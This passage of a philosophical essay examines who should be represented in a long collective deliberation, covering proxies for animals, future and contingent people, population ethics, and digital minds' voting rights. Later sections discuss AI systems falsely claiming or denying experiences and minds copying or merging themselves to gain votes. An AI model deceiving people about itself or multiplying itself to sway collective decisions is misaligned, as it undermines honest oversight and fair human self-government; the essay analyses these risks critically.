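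In March 2010, Swiss voters considered an initiative that would have required every canton to provide a lawyer to represent animals. About 70% voted no, and the initiative failed in every canton, including Zurich, which already had such a lawyer. Zurich abolished the post at the end of that year, as a new federal code of criminal procedure came into force, and the canton's veterinary office took over the right to take part in cases. Animals there still have a representative, but the office also has duties to the farmers it inspects.

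The referendum shows how insecure a proxy's position is, since the animals Goetschel represented had no part in creating his post and could do nothing to save it. The result isn't evidence that he did his job badly, because a voter could have admired his work and still thought the rest of the country didn't need such a lawyer.

### Weights, numbers and insects

If proxies cast votes for animals, somebody has to decide how many votes each animal gets. In the best-known attempt to compare animals, the philosopher Bob Fischer and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of "welfare ranges" in 2023. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the worst and best states it can be in at any one time, with the human range set at 1. The researchers looked for evidence of traits that might go with richer or more intense experience, such as certain kinds of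 learning and emotional behaviour. They combined this evidence in several ways and lowered the results to allow for the chance that a species feels nothing.

Their middle estimate of welfare range was 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.013 for black soldier flies. If each individual's vote is weighted by welfare range, a group's total weight is its estimate multiplied by the rough number of living individuals. The table applies the estimate for black soldier flies to all insects, which is a crude simplification.

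| Group | Alive at one time | Welfare range | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 1 | 8 billion |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 0.515 | 0.5 billion |
| Chickens | 27 billion | 0.332 | 9 billion |
| Insects | 10 billion billion | 0.013 | 130 million billion |

Chickens would narrowly outvote humanity, and insects would outvote it by about 16 million to one. Lowering the estimate of how much an average insect counts would reverse the insect result only if the estimate fell below a billionth of a person, and nobody knows enough about insect minds to defend a figure that precise.

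The estimates are also very uncertain for better-known animals. The researchers' 90% range for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, so the total for chickens could be anywhere from 54 million to 23 billion. The researchers assumed that well-being consists of pleasure and pain. Someone who thinks that friendship or understanding matters in itself would probably give humans more weight.

A welfare range isn't yet a stake, because it leaves out how much a particular decision would change. Leaving aside how long the effects last, a group's total stake is roughly

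$$N \times w \times f,$$

where *N* is the number of individuals, *w* is the welfare range and *f* is the share of that range that the decision puts at risk. Suppose a ban on intensive farming would improve chickens' lives by half of their range and cost humans 1% of theirs. The chickens' stake would be about 4.5 billion and the humans' 80 million, a ratio of 56 to 1. Insects would have little at stake in that decision. They would have a great deal at stake in one about how to use the Earth's land or whether to take ecosystems to other planets, and even if it put only a millionth of their range at risk, their total would be about 130 billion.

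So a vote weighted by stakes would give the proxies for insects control of many of the largest decisions. A committed utilitarian could accept that in principle, just as they could accept that the claims of super-beneficiaries outweigh human ones. In practice, though, the proxies with the most votes would know the least about what those they represented wanted, and a small error about whether ants feel pain would matter more than everything that eight billion people had said.

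Capping each individual's votes would not stop animals from outvoting humans, because there are so many of them. A cap on all animals together would work, but any particular figure, such as a fifth of the seats, would be arbitrary. Unlike a group's share of the votes, its chance to be heard doesn't have to grow with its size. One good witness can tell an assembly that ten billion billion insects may be able to suffer, and the members can take that number seriously without giving her a vote for each insect.

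### Whether proxies speak only for themselves

Even a proxy with few votes might use her position to promote her own opinions. Santos Campos (2024) argues in *The Semi-Future Democracy* that this problem undermines the whole idea of representing future people. Experts can forecast the climate, but they can only guess at future people's moral views, and will tend to imagine people who share their own. Nothing stops a proxy from pursuing a different agenda once in office. If she also has a vote as a citizen, her opinion counts twice. Hardly anyone would hand their right to vote to a stranger they could not choose, contact or hold to account, so Santos Campos concludes that democracies should stop calling such arrangements representation.

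Santos Campos is right that no proxy is as good as one's own vote. But people born in 2300 cannot vote today, so their only alternative to an imperfect proxy is no proxy. He thinks their interests can give present governments strong moral reasons to act. Somebody still has to notice when a government disregards those reasons, and a person with that job is much like a proxy.

He also suggests asking whether people in the past could have represented us. A medieval landlord who claimed to speak for the twenty-first century would have been wrong about our views on religion and women, but he could have known that we would not want poisoned wells. This supports giving proxies narrow mandates. A proxy for future people could argue against catastrophes, lasting pollution and irreversible choices, and leave it to later generations to decide what a good life is. A proxy for hens could speak about pain,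 fear and confinement, on which their behaviour provides evidence, without claiming to know what a hen would want after centuries of reflection.

A narrow mandate does not make a proxy neutral. Asking to keep a choice reversible usually means asking for delay, which harms some of those affected. If the long reflection were considering whether to end intensive farming, a proxy for future people might reasonably want another fifty years of argument, while a proxy for chickens would point to the generations of birds that would live and die in sheds in the meantime.

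A mistaken proxy can do less damage if she can only delay decisions, because the assembly can overrule her once the delay ends. Setälä discusses Michael MacKenzie's proposal for a second chamber of randomly selected citizens, which would examine how bills affect later generations and could delay their passage. In a long reflection, proxies might be able to send back any irreversible proposal once or twice, with reasons that the assembly had to answer. This would suit future people better than animals already in sheds, who need a way to force decisions more than a way to delay them. A right to put proposals on the agenda would serve these animals better.

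In the long run, John and MacAskill want to go further and create a legislative chamber for future generations whose consent every law would need. Its members, mostly citizens chosen by lot, would receive pensions that depended on how well things had gone decades later, perhaps as judged by the chamber sitting then, which would expect its own successors to judge it in turn. The pensions are an ingenious substitute for the threat of dismissal, but they only give members a reason to care about outcomes within their own lifetimes. They also rely on later judges being free to disapprove. If an earlier decision about values had shaped the judges' education, they might award generous pensions to the people who had made the worst mistakes.

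A more immediate check is to appoint several proxies for the same beings and choose them in different ways. For chickens, an assembly might hear from a welfare scientist who accepts farming, a campaigner who wants to abolish it and someone who has kept hens for thirty years. If all three say that cages cause suffering, the claim is hard to dismiss as one person's ideology. Where they disagree, the assembly learns which claims rest on evidence about hens and which on views about farming. Appointing several proxies can't correct a prejudice they all share, and they will all be human and alive at the same time. Evidence may also be unable to settle disagreements about future people, so the assembly would have to decide for itself and explain its decision publicly.

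## People who will exist only if the decision goes one way

A proxy for people born in 2300 is trying to influence a decision that will itself affect who those people are. The British philosopher Derek Parfit explained that a child conceived some months later would be a different child, because it would grow from a different pair of cells, and that any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he gives the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thinks such effects spread until, after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born if the community had chosen a different policy.

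Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy. The policy raises the standard of living slightly for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. Their lives are still worth living, and under the safe policy they would never have existed, so the risky policy is not worse for them. He contrasts this with a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his laziness makes the victims worse off. The non-identity problem is that the community's choice also seems wrong, although it is worse for nobody.

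Parfit thought an act could be wrong without having a victim. He compared two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases of the same disability a year. One treats women during pregnancy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, which means they would have different children. Only cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, but Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He admitted that some people he knew didn't share his intuitions.

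An energy policy has the side effect of changing which people will exist. In a long reflection, the participants might have to choose deliberately how many people there will be and whether they will be human.

### Two populations

Contingent people are possible people who will exist only if a decision goes one way. Suppose the participants are choosing how to settle a new planet. Option A would create population X, 10 billion people with excellent lives, at 80 units of well-being each. Option B would create population Y, 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each. The eight billion people already alive would have 50 units each under A and 51 under B, because B is cheaper. Whichever option the participants chose, the people it created would be glad of the choice. The sizes of X and Y come from an example by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö in *Future People,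 the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*.

The simplest rule is to count only people who will exist whatever is decided. Here those are the living, and B wins because it gives them 8 billion more units in total. But B would also win if everyone in Y were in constant agony. Tännsjö doubts that anyone alive a few generations after a major political decision would have existed whatever was decided, except perhaps in places so isolated that the decision hardly affects them. If he is right, the rule gives almost no weight to the far future, even though the deliberation is mostly about it.

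Another rule is to count the living and everyone the chosen option creates. Assume that people with lives worth living benefit from being created. If the participants choose A, X counts, and A was right because X would have lost 800 billion units under B. If they choose B, Y counts instead, and B was right because both Y and the living would have been worse off under A. Whichever option the participants choose turns out to be right under this rule, so it can't help them choose.

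Under the same rule, every option is wrong when the lives at issue are bad. For example, a plan might bring living people a small gain but create ten billion people in agony. If the participants adopt the plan, those people count, and the choice was clearly wrong. If they reject it, those people never exist and don't count, so rejecting it was also wrong, because living people missed out on the gain.

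Philosophers call the view behind this rule moral actualism, and it has few defenders. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, argues against it. Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues against two versions, one that counts only people who ever actually exist and one that judges each act by the people who would exist if it were performed. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024) adds a case in which a utilitarian who counts only actual people must make choices that are worse for everyone she counts.

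The remaining option seems to be to count all possible people. If proxies cast one vote for each person in X and Y, and everyone votes for their own interests, B wins by 19 billion votes to 10 billion. Tännsjö thinks this is plainly the wrong answer, and considers weighting each vote by how much the person has at stake compared with never existing. X then has 800 billion votes, against 11 billion for Y and 8 billion for the living, so A wins. But if Y had more than 792 billion people, B would win again, even though each of those lives would be barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Giving the proxies vetoes would be no better, since each could block the other's option.

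It is also unclear whether people who never exist have any claims. If the participants choose A, the people in Y will never exist, so none of them can be disappointed. *Mistakes with nonexistent people* replies that such arguments treat value as a property of particular circumstances, when it lies in the comparison between the circumstances people could choose. The participants have to compare A with B before either population exists, which they can hardly do without considering what both would be like.

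On an intermediate view, possible people have a claim against being created to suffer but no claim to be created. A proxy could object to an option that would make her clients miserable, but she could not vote for an option just because it would bring them into existence. This explains why creating ten billion people in agony would be wrong, but it doesn't help us choose between A and B, because nobody in either population would have a miserable life. B would then win because it gives each living person an extra unit.

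### Whether political decisions affect future people at all

Tännsjö uses the non-identity problem to defend the all-affected principle. One could object that political decisions affect future people, who can't take part in them, so the principle is impossible to satisfy. The usual reply is to give future people representatives. Tännsjö rejects this because future people can't hold representatives responsible. He also rejects including only the affected people who are available, since that could bias the decision in favour of those who are included.

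He solves this by denying that political decisions affect people who live several generations later. He argues that the people who will exist owe their existence to those decisions, so the decisions don't make their lives better or worse than they would otherwise have been. People who could have existed but never do can't be affected at all. He applies this even to people with miserable lives, arguing that never creating them would not have improved their situation. If he is right, the living can choose between A and B by themselves without excluding anyone the principle covers.

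Tännsjö still thinks disposing of nuclear waste carelessly is wrong, even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Adding up people's interests in a vote can't account for a wrong of that kind, so he proposes that when the far future is at issue, living voters try to find the morally correct answer, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, instead of voting for what suits them. This fits the purpose of a long reflection well. But it relies on there being correct answers that voters can find, and on voters being willing to choose A although it leaves each of them a unit worse off.

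In *Non-identity*, the political scientist Michael Rose (2019) objects to the non-identity argument in general. He argues that it would sanctify any status quo, because later people would have to accept whatever their predecessors did. Tännsjö can answer that people in Y can call B wrong, as long as they don't say it wronged them. Some philosophers would reject even that restriction because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, they hold that a choice can harm or wrong a person without making her worse off. If polluted water under option B gave a woman in Y a painful disease, her pain would be real even though she would not have existed under A. On that account, B does affect her, and the objection Tännsjö wanted to avoid applies again.

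His argument is also weaker against the all-subjected principle. Barrett and Schmidt note that the non-identity problem threatens the inclusion of future people under the all-affected principle, while the main threat under the all-subjected principle is Beckman's point that future people can repeal the laws they inherit. A law can bind someone who owes her existence to it. If A included a constitution that nobody could amend, the people in X would live under rules they had no part in making, even if they were glad to be alive.

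This gives X a conditional claim. If the participants create X, they should leave it able to change its own rules, but the claim doesn't entitle X to be created. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Beckman (2023) argues that proxies for future generations may be feasible, but that future generations cannot have constitutional power, meaning the power to determine the rules of the political framework. If he is right, no proxy could make up for a constitution that X could not amend.

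### Interests that anyone would have

Rose also makes the practical point that, since nobody knows who future people will be, their representatives can only speak for general interests, as politicians do for most living citizens. A proxy could therefore represent whoever ends up living on the planet by arguing for clean water, peace and the freedom to change course.

People who heard Tännsjö present his paper suggested that future people will share an interest in safe nuclear waste, whoever they are. He answers that each of them, if her life is worth living, must be glad of the policy that led to her existence, and that they can't share an interest that none of them has individually. But their proxy only has to ask for good conditions for whoever comes to exist, much as an architect can follow fire regulations without knowing who will live in the building. Tännsjö's answer would be a good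 one if the proxy had to show that future people wished history had gone differently.

This works well for decisions that affect every possible population in the same way, but the choice between A and B is harder. A proxy who asks which life anyone would rather have will choose A, because 80 units are better than 1. By the same reasoning, she would prefer a planet with a single inhabitant at 81 units to one with 10 billion people at 80. Although she meant to be neutral about who exists, she has taken a controversial position on population size.

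General interests also become less useful the more the options differ in the kinds of beings they would create. Humans on two different planets would both need water and company, but a mind that runs on a computer might need neither.

### Consideration without seats

Several writers would take future people's interests into account without representing them. Santos Campos's *Representing the Future* (2020) argues that legislators can't represent existing and future people on equal terms, because the identities and numbers of future people are unknown and an endless series of generations would form a permanent supermajority. He suggests that legislators attend to children, whose interests overlap with those of children born later. *Future generations in democracy* lists drawbacks of genuine representation, including unequal political power and distorted deliberation, and concludes that what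 matters is to deliberate impartially and give everyone's interests enough weight. Könczöl's *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* (2013) holds that future people have no actual rights or interests to represent, and would base institutions on the psychological fact that living people care about future people.

Könczöl's foundation may be strong enough for grandchildren. It is less reliable for a population that will exist only if we choose certain options and may be nothing like us, because living people may not care what happens to it.

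The case for some form of representation depends partly on what makes democracy valuable. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, suggest that if its value lies in discussion among free and equal people, including people who don't exist can hardly improve the discussion. If its value lies in fair distribution, including them makes sense, provided people have obligations to later generations. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, reports an answer to the point about discussion. Representatives of future people can contribute arguments that nobody else has reason to make, and everyone else will have to justify their proposals to these representatives.

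The participants could get most of this benefit from two advocates without votes. One would describe life in X and the other life in Y, and each would look for weaknesses in the other's account. This seems the best arrangement for contingent people, because nobody has to decide beforehand how many votes a possible person deserves. After hearing both advocates, the participants would still have to decide how much each population's well-being should count.

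### A second circle

That decision requires a theory of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. The table shows which option some simple theories favour when Y has 11 billion people and when it has 900 billion.

| What matters | Y has 11 billion | Y has 900 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone who exists is worse off than they could have been | B | B |
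| Total well-being | A | B |
| Average well-being | A | A |
| Total well-being above 5 units per life | A | A |

The first row is a simple person-affecting view, which favours B because living people could complain about A, while nobody could complain about B. In the last row, a life below 5 units counts against an option, so adding people to Y makes B worse.

Every rule for representing contingent people favours some of these theories over others. Tännsjö acknowledges that if possible people had votes in proportion to their stakes in being alive, democratic institutions would act in line with total utilitarianism. As a total utilitarian, he doesn't mind this, but he expects many people would. Someone with a person-affecting view would consider it illegitimate to give X and Y votes. A total utilitarian could reply that excluding them unfairly favours the living.

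The participants need a theory of population ethics to decide how to represent contingent people, but finding one is among the tasks of the deliberation. This circularity is harder to resolve than the one about who decides who takes part. All living humans can form a provisional constituency and admit others later, but they can't admit people whose existence their decision has already prevented.

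They have no agreed theory to rely on either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long search for a theory that avoids both the non-identity problem and the repugnant conclusion, and some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant. An essay by the Center for Reducing Suffering traces part of the disagreement to different intuitions about questions such as whether some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering.

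A moral parliament would reduce the circularity by giving seats to several theories of population ethics, so no one would have to pick one first. Its delegates might look for a division of resources that satisfied most of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives an example in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. A total utilitarian would think this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because there would be so much wealth to share.

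The participants could likewise settle some planets as in A and others as in B. This would satisfy people who want more of something good, but not people who think one of the options is wrong. If B involved terrible suffering for a few, someone who believed no amount of happiness could make up for it would object to even one such planet.

### Successors designed to approve

You can be glad to exist without approving of the decision that led to your existence. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad he was born and still condemn the war that drove them there. Tännsjö claims only that people with good lives are unlikely to protest on the basis of their own interests. People in Y could still call B a moral mistake, and later generations could learn from their criticism.

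That criticism would be worth much less if the participants had designed Y to think well of B. Creating huge numbers of such minds to win votes would be a separate problem, but even a few would falsely reassure their makers. The participants might design Y this way with good intentions, because if they sincerely believe B is right, they will want their successors to understand why.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that creators should design and treat AIs that can judge their own creation so that those AIs are likely to approve of it. A creator could meet this standard by giving a mind a good life or by making it easy to please. Bostrom and Shulman therefore add that people should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve, and they warn particularly against "engineered consent to misery". If makers designed a mind to be grateful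 for a miserable life, its gratitude would do nothing to justify creating it.

Neither proposal deals with successors who are happy but mistaken. The people in X might have excellent lives, but their designers might have made them unable to doubt that A was right. They would approve of their creation and not be miserable, yet if A was a moral error, they would never discover it. Bostrom and Shulman make another proposal that is more useful here, which is to avoid making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

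One objection is that every generation shapes the values of the next, and nobody thinks parents wrong their children by teaching them to be kind. Bostrom and Shulman agree that giving AIs specific motivations isn't generally wrong. They prefer new minds whose preferences don't clash strongly with those of the existing population, so that an arrangement acceptable to everyone remains possible. That is a sensible way to avoid conflict, but the more closely designers match their successors' preferences to their own, the less they can learn from the successors' approval.

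Unlike designers of new minds, parents can't guarantee what their children will believe. Children raised in a faith sometimes leave it, so when they stay, that is some evidence that it suits them. Designers who wanted similar evidence could make new minds kind and curious without building in an opinion of the deliberation's verdict. They could also have several independent groups design the minds, so that not all of them shared one group's blind spots. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that saved earlier versions of a digital mind could veto later changes to it. This would protect minds that already exist, but a newly created mind has no earlier version to consult.

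A created population's disapproval would be more informative than its approval. If people condemned their own creation even though their makers had designed them to approve of it, the makers would have strong evidence that they had gone wrong. But by then those people would already exist, and the makers could no longer choose the other population.

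## Digital minds and the copying of voters

Advocates without votes may be enough for people who might never exist, but a digital mind that already existed could ask for a vote of its own. Some digital minds might be AI systems, and others might be uploads, which emulate particular human brains. Suppose a retired judge dies and her upload asks to join the long reflection. It has her memories, argues as she did and cares about the same things. The fact that it runs on chips would not be enough reason for the organisers to turn it away.

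Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against that kind of prejudice. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways, for instance if one grew up and the other was copied from a file.

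They mention two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, so a human baby counts for more than its abilities alone would justify. Shelly Kagan thinks that what a being could easily have been also matters, which gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. Neither exception would exclude the judge's upload, which has friends and ordinary human abilities.

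The principles are less helpful with AI systems that are unlike any human, because nobody knows how to check whether such different minds have the same experience. Equal status also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman allow that a law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if similar minds with a different origin kept full rights.

### Whether a voter has to feel anything

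Most of the debate about AI systems' moral status concerns sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a being can be a full member of political society without being sentient. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people are free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them for their own sake. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes life worthwhile.

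Rawls's definition doesn't mention sentience, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires it, since observers can reasonably attribute both from behaviour. They also argue against adding a sentience requirement. Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people of different faiths and philosophies could share, and theories of consciousness are as disputed as religions. Any threshold of sentience would be arbitrary, because it is hard to say why a system as sentient as a house sparrow should qualify when one as sentient as an ant does not. If status rose with sentience instead, society would have castes, and a human with unusually dull feelings would be in a lower one. The excluded would also have to prove their own sentience, which nobody can do.

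Someone who thinks sentience is essential will object that the capacity to suffer matters most. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that people owe one another more than relief from suffering, and that pigs have gained little from the general agreement that they are sentient. But that doesn't show that a being without feelings has anything to lose. A vote protects the voter's interests, and it is unclear how being outvoted would harm a system without feelings. Perhaps it loses the chance to achieve its aims, but the long reflection would have to answer whether that matters if the system can't mind the loss.

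Leaving sentience out isn't neutral, either. A citizen who believes that unfeeling machines have no claims would have to share power with them on a basis she rejects. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that a sentience requirement would also impose terms that people on the other side reject. That seems right, but the two possible errors would not be equally harmful if someone can produce unfeeling voters by the million.

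Developers could also train a system to act fairly without giving it a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require dispositions that are stable over time, and they doubt that a program running for a few minutes could be a person. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they expect that one would only if its makers designed it to. Requiring the second moral power provides some protection because it excludes a mind that could never revise its values, though it would still admit one that could revise them but hardly ever did.

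They describe four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons: add a sentience requirement, abandon Rawls's conception, give such persons the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what persons owe one another. Lazar once defended abandoning the conception, but the two now tentatively favour rethinking, partly because what makes an artificial person the same individual over time would differ so much from the human case. They say that artificial persons would be entitled to "full political enfranchisement", but given these differences, this need not mean one vote for each copy.

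The public may be less generous toward digital minds. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. They asked participants to assume that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later. In the median forecast, 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Participants gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be persistently claiming civil rights.

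These are guesses about a distant public, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also defined digital minds as systems with subjective experience, so support for systems without it might be lower. But if the forecasts are roughly right, a constituency of all living humans would probably refuse to admit digital minds at first. It also couldn't settle the matter by asking AI systems whether they have experiences, because some would answer falsely. The median participant expected 14% of AI systems built for conversation to claim falsely that they have experiences, and 11.5% of digital minds to deny falsely that they do.

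### How quickly copies could outnumber everyone

If a mind and all its copies double in number *t* times, one mind becomes

$$2^t$$

minds, and 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion. A mind that doubled once a year would therefore outnumber eight billion humans after 33 years, and one that doubled daily would do so after 33 days. It could win a vote sooner than that. If humans split 52 to 48 on a proposal, the margin would be 320 million votes, and 29 doublings would be enough to reverse the result.

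The number of digital minds could plausibly double every year, though daily doubling would soon run out of computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a humanoid robot able to replace a skilled worker could pay for itself in less than six months, so the robot population might double within months. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his plausible figures span several orders of magnitude. He doesn't expect a shortage of computing power to be the main limit.

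Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He must still decide what counts as one individual. A single model on one cluster of chips might talk with a hundred people as a virtual friend to each. He counts a hundred minds, because each has its own relationship with a user, but an electoral officer could just as reasonably count one.

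Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person-one ...". Majority rule can't solve the problem by itself, because May's anonymity condition prevents it from distinguishing a million copies of one mind from a million unrelated voters. The problem can arise even if nobody is plotting to win, since minds that like making copies of themselves will become more common than minds that don't. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the values of existing electorates could give way to whatever reproduces fastest in the short run.

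### Slower copying and longer waits

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft* (2026), imagines a rich AI person, Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. A waiting period would stop the duplicates from registering in time. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, because the eighteen years that human children wait seems excessive for minds that are adult from the start.

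A waiting period only delays the point at which copies outvote humanity. If a mind's copies double in number every year and each must wait seven years to vote, they will have more votes than humanity after 40 years instead of 33. If they double every day, it will take seven years and 33 days. Someone who could start copying seven years earlier would lose nothing to the wait. The delay would help before a snap election, but much less in a deliberation meant to last for centuries.

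Limiting how often a mind may copy itself is also less effective than it may seem. Schwitzgebel points out that even with one copy a year, an AI population could grow a thousandfold in a decade. If Robo-Elon's million duplicates followed that rule, they and their copies would outnumber humanity after 13 years. Schwitzgebel also discusses a stricter alternative, which is to give AI persons something like human reproduction, with comparable costs and delays. If this meant that their numbers doubled every 25 years, one mind would need 825 years to outnumber eight billion humans, but a billion minds would match them in 75. A long reflection might last long enough for either to happen. Only a limit on the total number of AI minds would permanently prevent them from outnumbering humans, for instance a rule that allowed a new copy only when another mind had died.

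Humans would be outraged if a government let them have children only when somebody else died, and digital minds could object for the same reason. But digital minds, unlike humans, could each produce a thousand adult offspring in an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman think the freedom to reproduce would need adapting for AI systems, both because of its effect on elections and because a company might create minds with bad lives if they were profitable.

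Authorities would also have to enforce any limit inside privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report any crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. That would protect privacy quite well, but a single country that refused inspectors could supply voters to the rest of the world. Some people would also make copies illegally. An illegal copy has done nothing wrong by existing, but giving it a vote would reward whoever made it. Punishing the maker and withholding the vote would remove the reward, but it would also penalize the copy, which had no choice about being made.

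A temporary ban might be easier to defend. Caviola and Saad asked their participants whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether it was feasible. Of the 65 who answered, only eight thought it would be bad. The organisers of a long reflection could ask for a pause in copying before any irreversible vote. Some of those surveyed worried, however, that a pause would lead people to continue the work in secret, or that computing power would accumulate during it and people would create enormous numbers of minds as soon as the pause ended.

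### One vote for many copies

The other option is to let people copy minds freely and change how votes work. An obvious change is to have a mind that copies itself split its vote equally with the copy. If either copies itself again, it divides its half. As long as the copies agree with the original, copying doesn't change the vote totals, so it no longer brings any political advantage.

Schwitzgebel's example of duplication shows why splitting a vote among copies could be unfair. Shriya, an AI scientist, copies herself so that Shriya-1 can go to the laboratory while Shriya-2 stays at home with a baby. Each has half a vote. If Shriya-2 and all her descendants then copy themselves once a year for ten years, her half-vote is split among 1,024 minds, each with about one two-thousandth of a vote, while Shriya-1 still has her half. If the law instead divided the original vote equally among all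 living copies, Shriya-1 would lose nearly all of her vote because of what Shriya-2 did. Human identical twins also begin as one, yet each gets a whole vote.

Another version would give each lineage, meaning an original mind and all its copies, a single undivided vote, and its members would decide together how to cast it. This hides disagreement, because if 600 of a thousand copies favour a proposal, the other 400 in effect vote for it too. Members would also still have an incentive to copy themselves, but to win votes within the lineage. If Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 disagree, Shriya-2 can make two more copies of herself and win by three to one.

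Both schemes depend on knowing what counts as a copy. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum of ways to create AI persons, from two parents blending their parameters to produce an infant that matures slowly, to exact duplication. In between, parents might choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and vary it a little. If only duplicates had to share a vote, copiers would order nearly identical "children" instead. If children had to share as well, either human parents would have to divide their votes with their children, or the law would treat humans and digital minds differently solely because of their origin.

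### Counting differences instead of minds

If copies are a problem because they are all alike, perhaps a copy should earn its own vote by becoming different. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that a duplicate's death would seem much less tragic a day after the copying than after years of separate life. Shriya-2 might start with a shared vote and get a whole one once her memories, habits and values had diverged enough from her sister's.

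A copier could pass such a test by changing only traits that don't matter to him, such as each copy's taste in music, and leaving its politics alone. The authorities could test political opinions instead, but that would reward copies for disagreeing with the original. A copy that had thought hard for twenty years and still agreed would get no vote. Human children often vote as their parents do, and nobody thinks they should lose their votes for it.

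A more general scheme would discount every vote by how similar the voter is to everyone else. Suppose officials score the similarity of any two minds from 0 to 1, and give each voter a weight of 1 divided by the sum of her similarities to all voters, including herself. If *n* minds all have similarity *s* to one another and none to anyone else, their combined weight is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}.$$

Exact copies have a similarity of 1, so a million of them share one vote. A million voters with a similarity of 0.5 share just under two votes.

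The same formula would be alarming if applied to humans. A million members of a close-knit faith, with a similarity of just 0.01, would have about 100 votes between them, while a million people with nothing in common would keep all of theirs. The discount would penalise agreement, including agreement that people had reached by listening to one another. Limiting it to digital minds would avoid that, but an upload could then lose most of its influence for resembling others, while a biological human with the same resemblance would lose none. That is hard to reconcile with substrate non-discrimination.

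### What copies add to the evidence

A better argument for discounting copies is that Condorcet's jury theorem depends on voters making independent errors. Suppose 101 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, so their majority is right about 84% of the time. An equally reliable mind then joins them and makes 101 copies of itself, which all vote as it does. The mind and its copies cast 102 of the 203 votes and decide every question, so the majority is now right only 55% of the time.

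Real copies might not always agree. Statisticians use the formula from the previous scheme to estimate how many independent opinions a group is equivalent to, where *s* is the correlation between its members' errors. If the correlation is 0.5, a million copies count as about two independent opinions, and adding another million barely changes that number.

Copies can still help one mind find out what it thinks. Schwitzgebel describes an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone who can't decide whether to marry makes a thousand duplicates and gives them plenty of time to think. If 900 reach the same conclusion, she would probably have reached it too. The duplicates cancel out the effects of mood and chance, which differ from one to the next. They can't correct a prejudice she had before the copying, because all thousand have it.

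If the long reflection is a search for moral errors, its organisers have good reason to hear what a copied mind thinks but little reason to count its view a million times. This argument weakens as copies lead separate lives, since a copy that has spent twenty years caring for sick people may know something the original doesn't. And if people get votes as a matter of fairness rather than for the evidence they provide, the jury theorem gives no reason to discount anyone's vote. Siblings who always agree still get one vote each, even though the second vote adds no new information.

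### Minds that merge

All these remedies assume that officials can tell how many minds there are. Schwitzgebel argues that beings that can divide and merge at will, which he calls "fission-fusion monsters", threaten any system of individual rights, because such a system needs stable, countable persons.

It is easy to stop a mind from gaining votes by dividing into a million copies just before a vote and merging again the next day. A waiting period gives the copies no votes, and vote-sharing gives them one between them. A slower version of this trick is much harder to deal with. Suppose a thousand copies live apart for seven years, qualify for their own votes, and then start merging their memories every night and separating again every morning. They have served the waiting period, were different enough to pass a divergence test when they took it, and have added no copies since they registered.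 But they start each day with the same memories, so it is doubtful that they are still a thousand voters.

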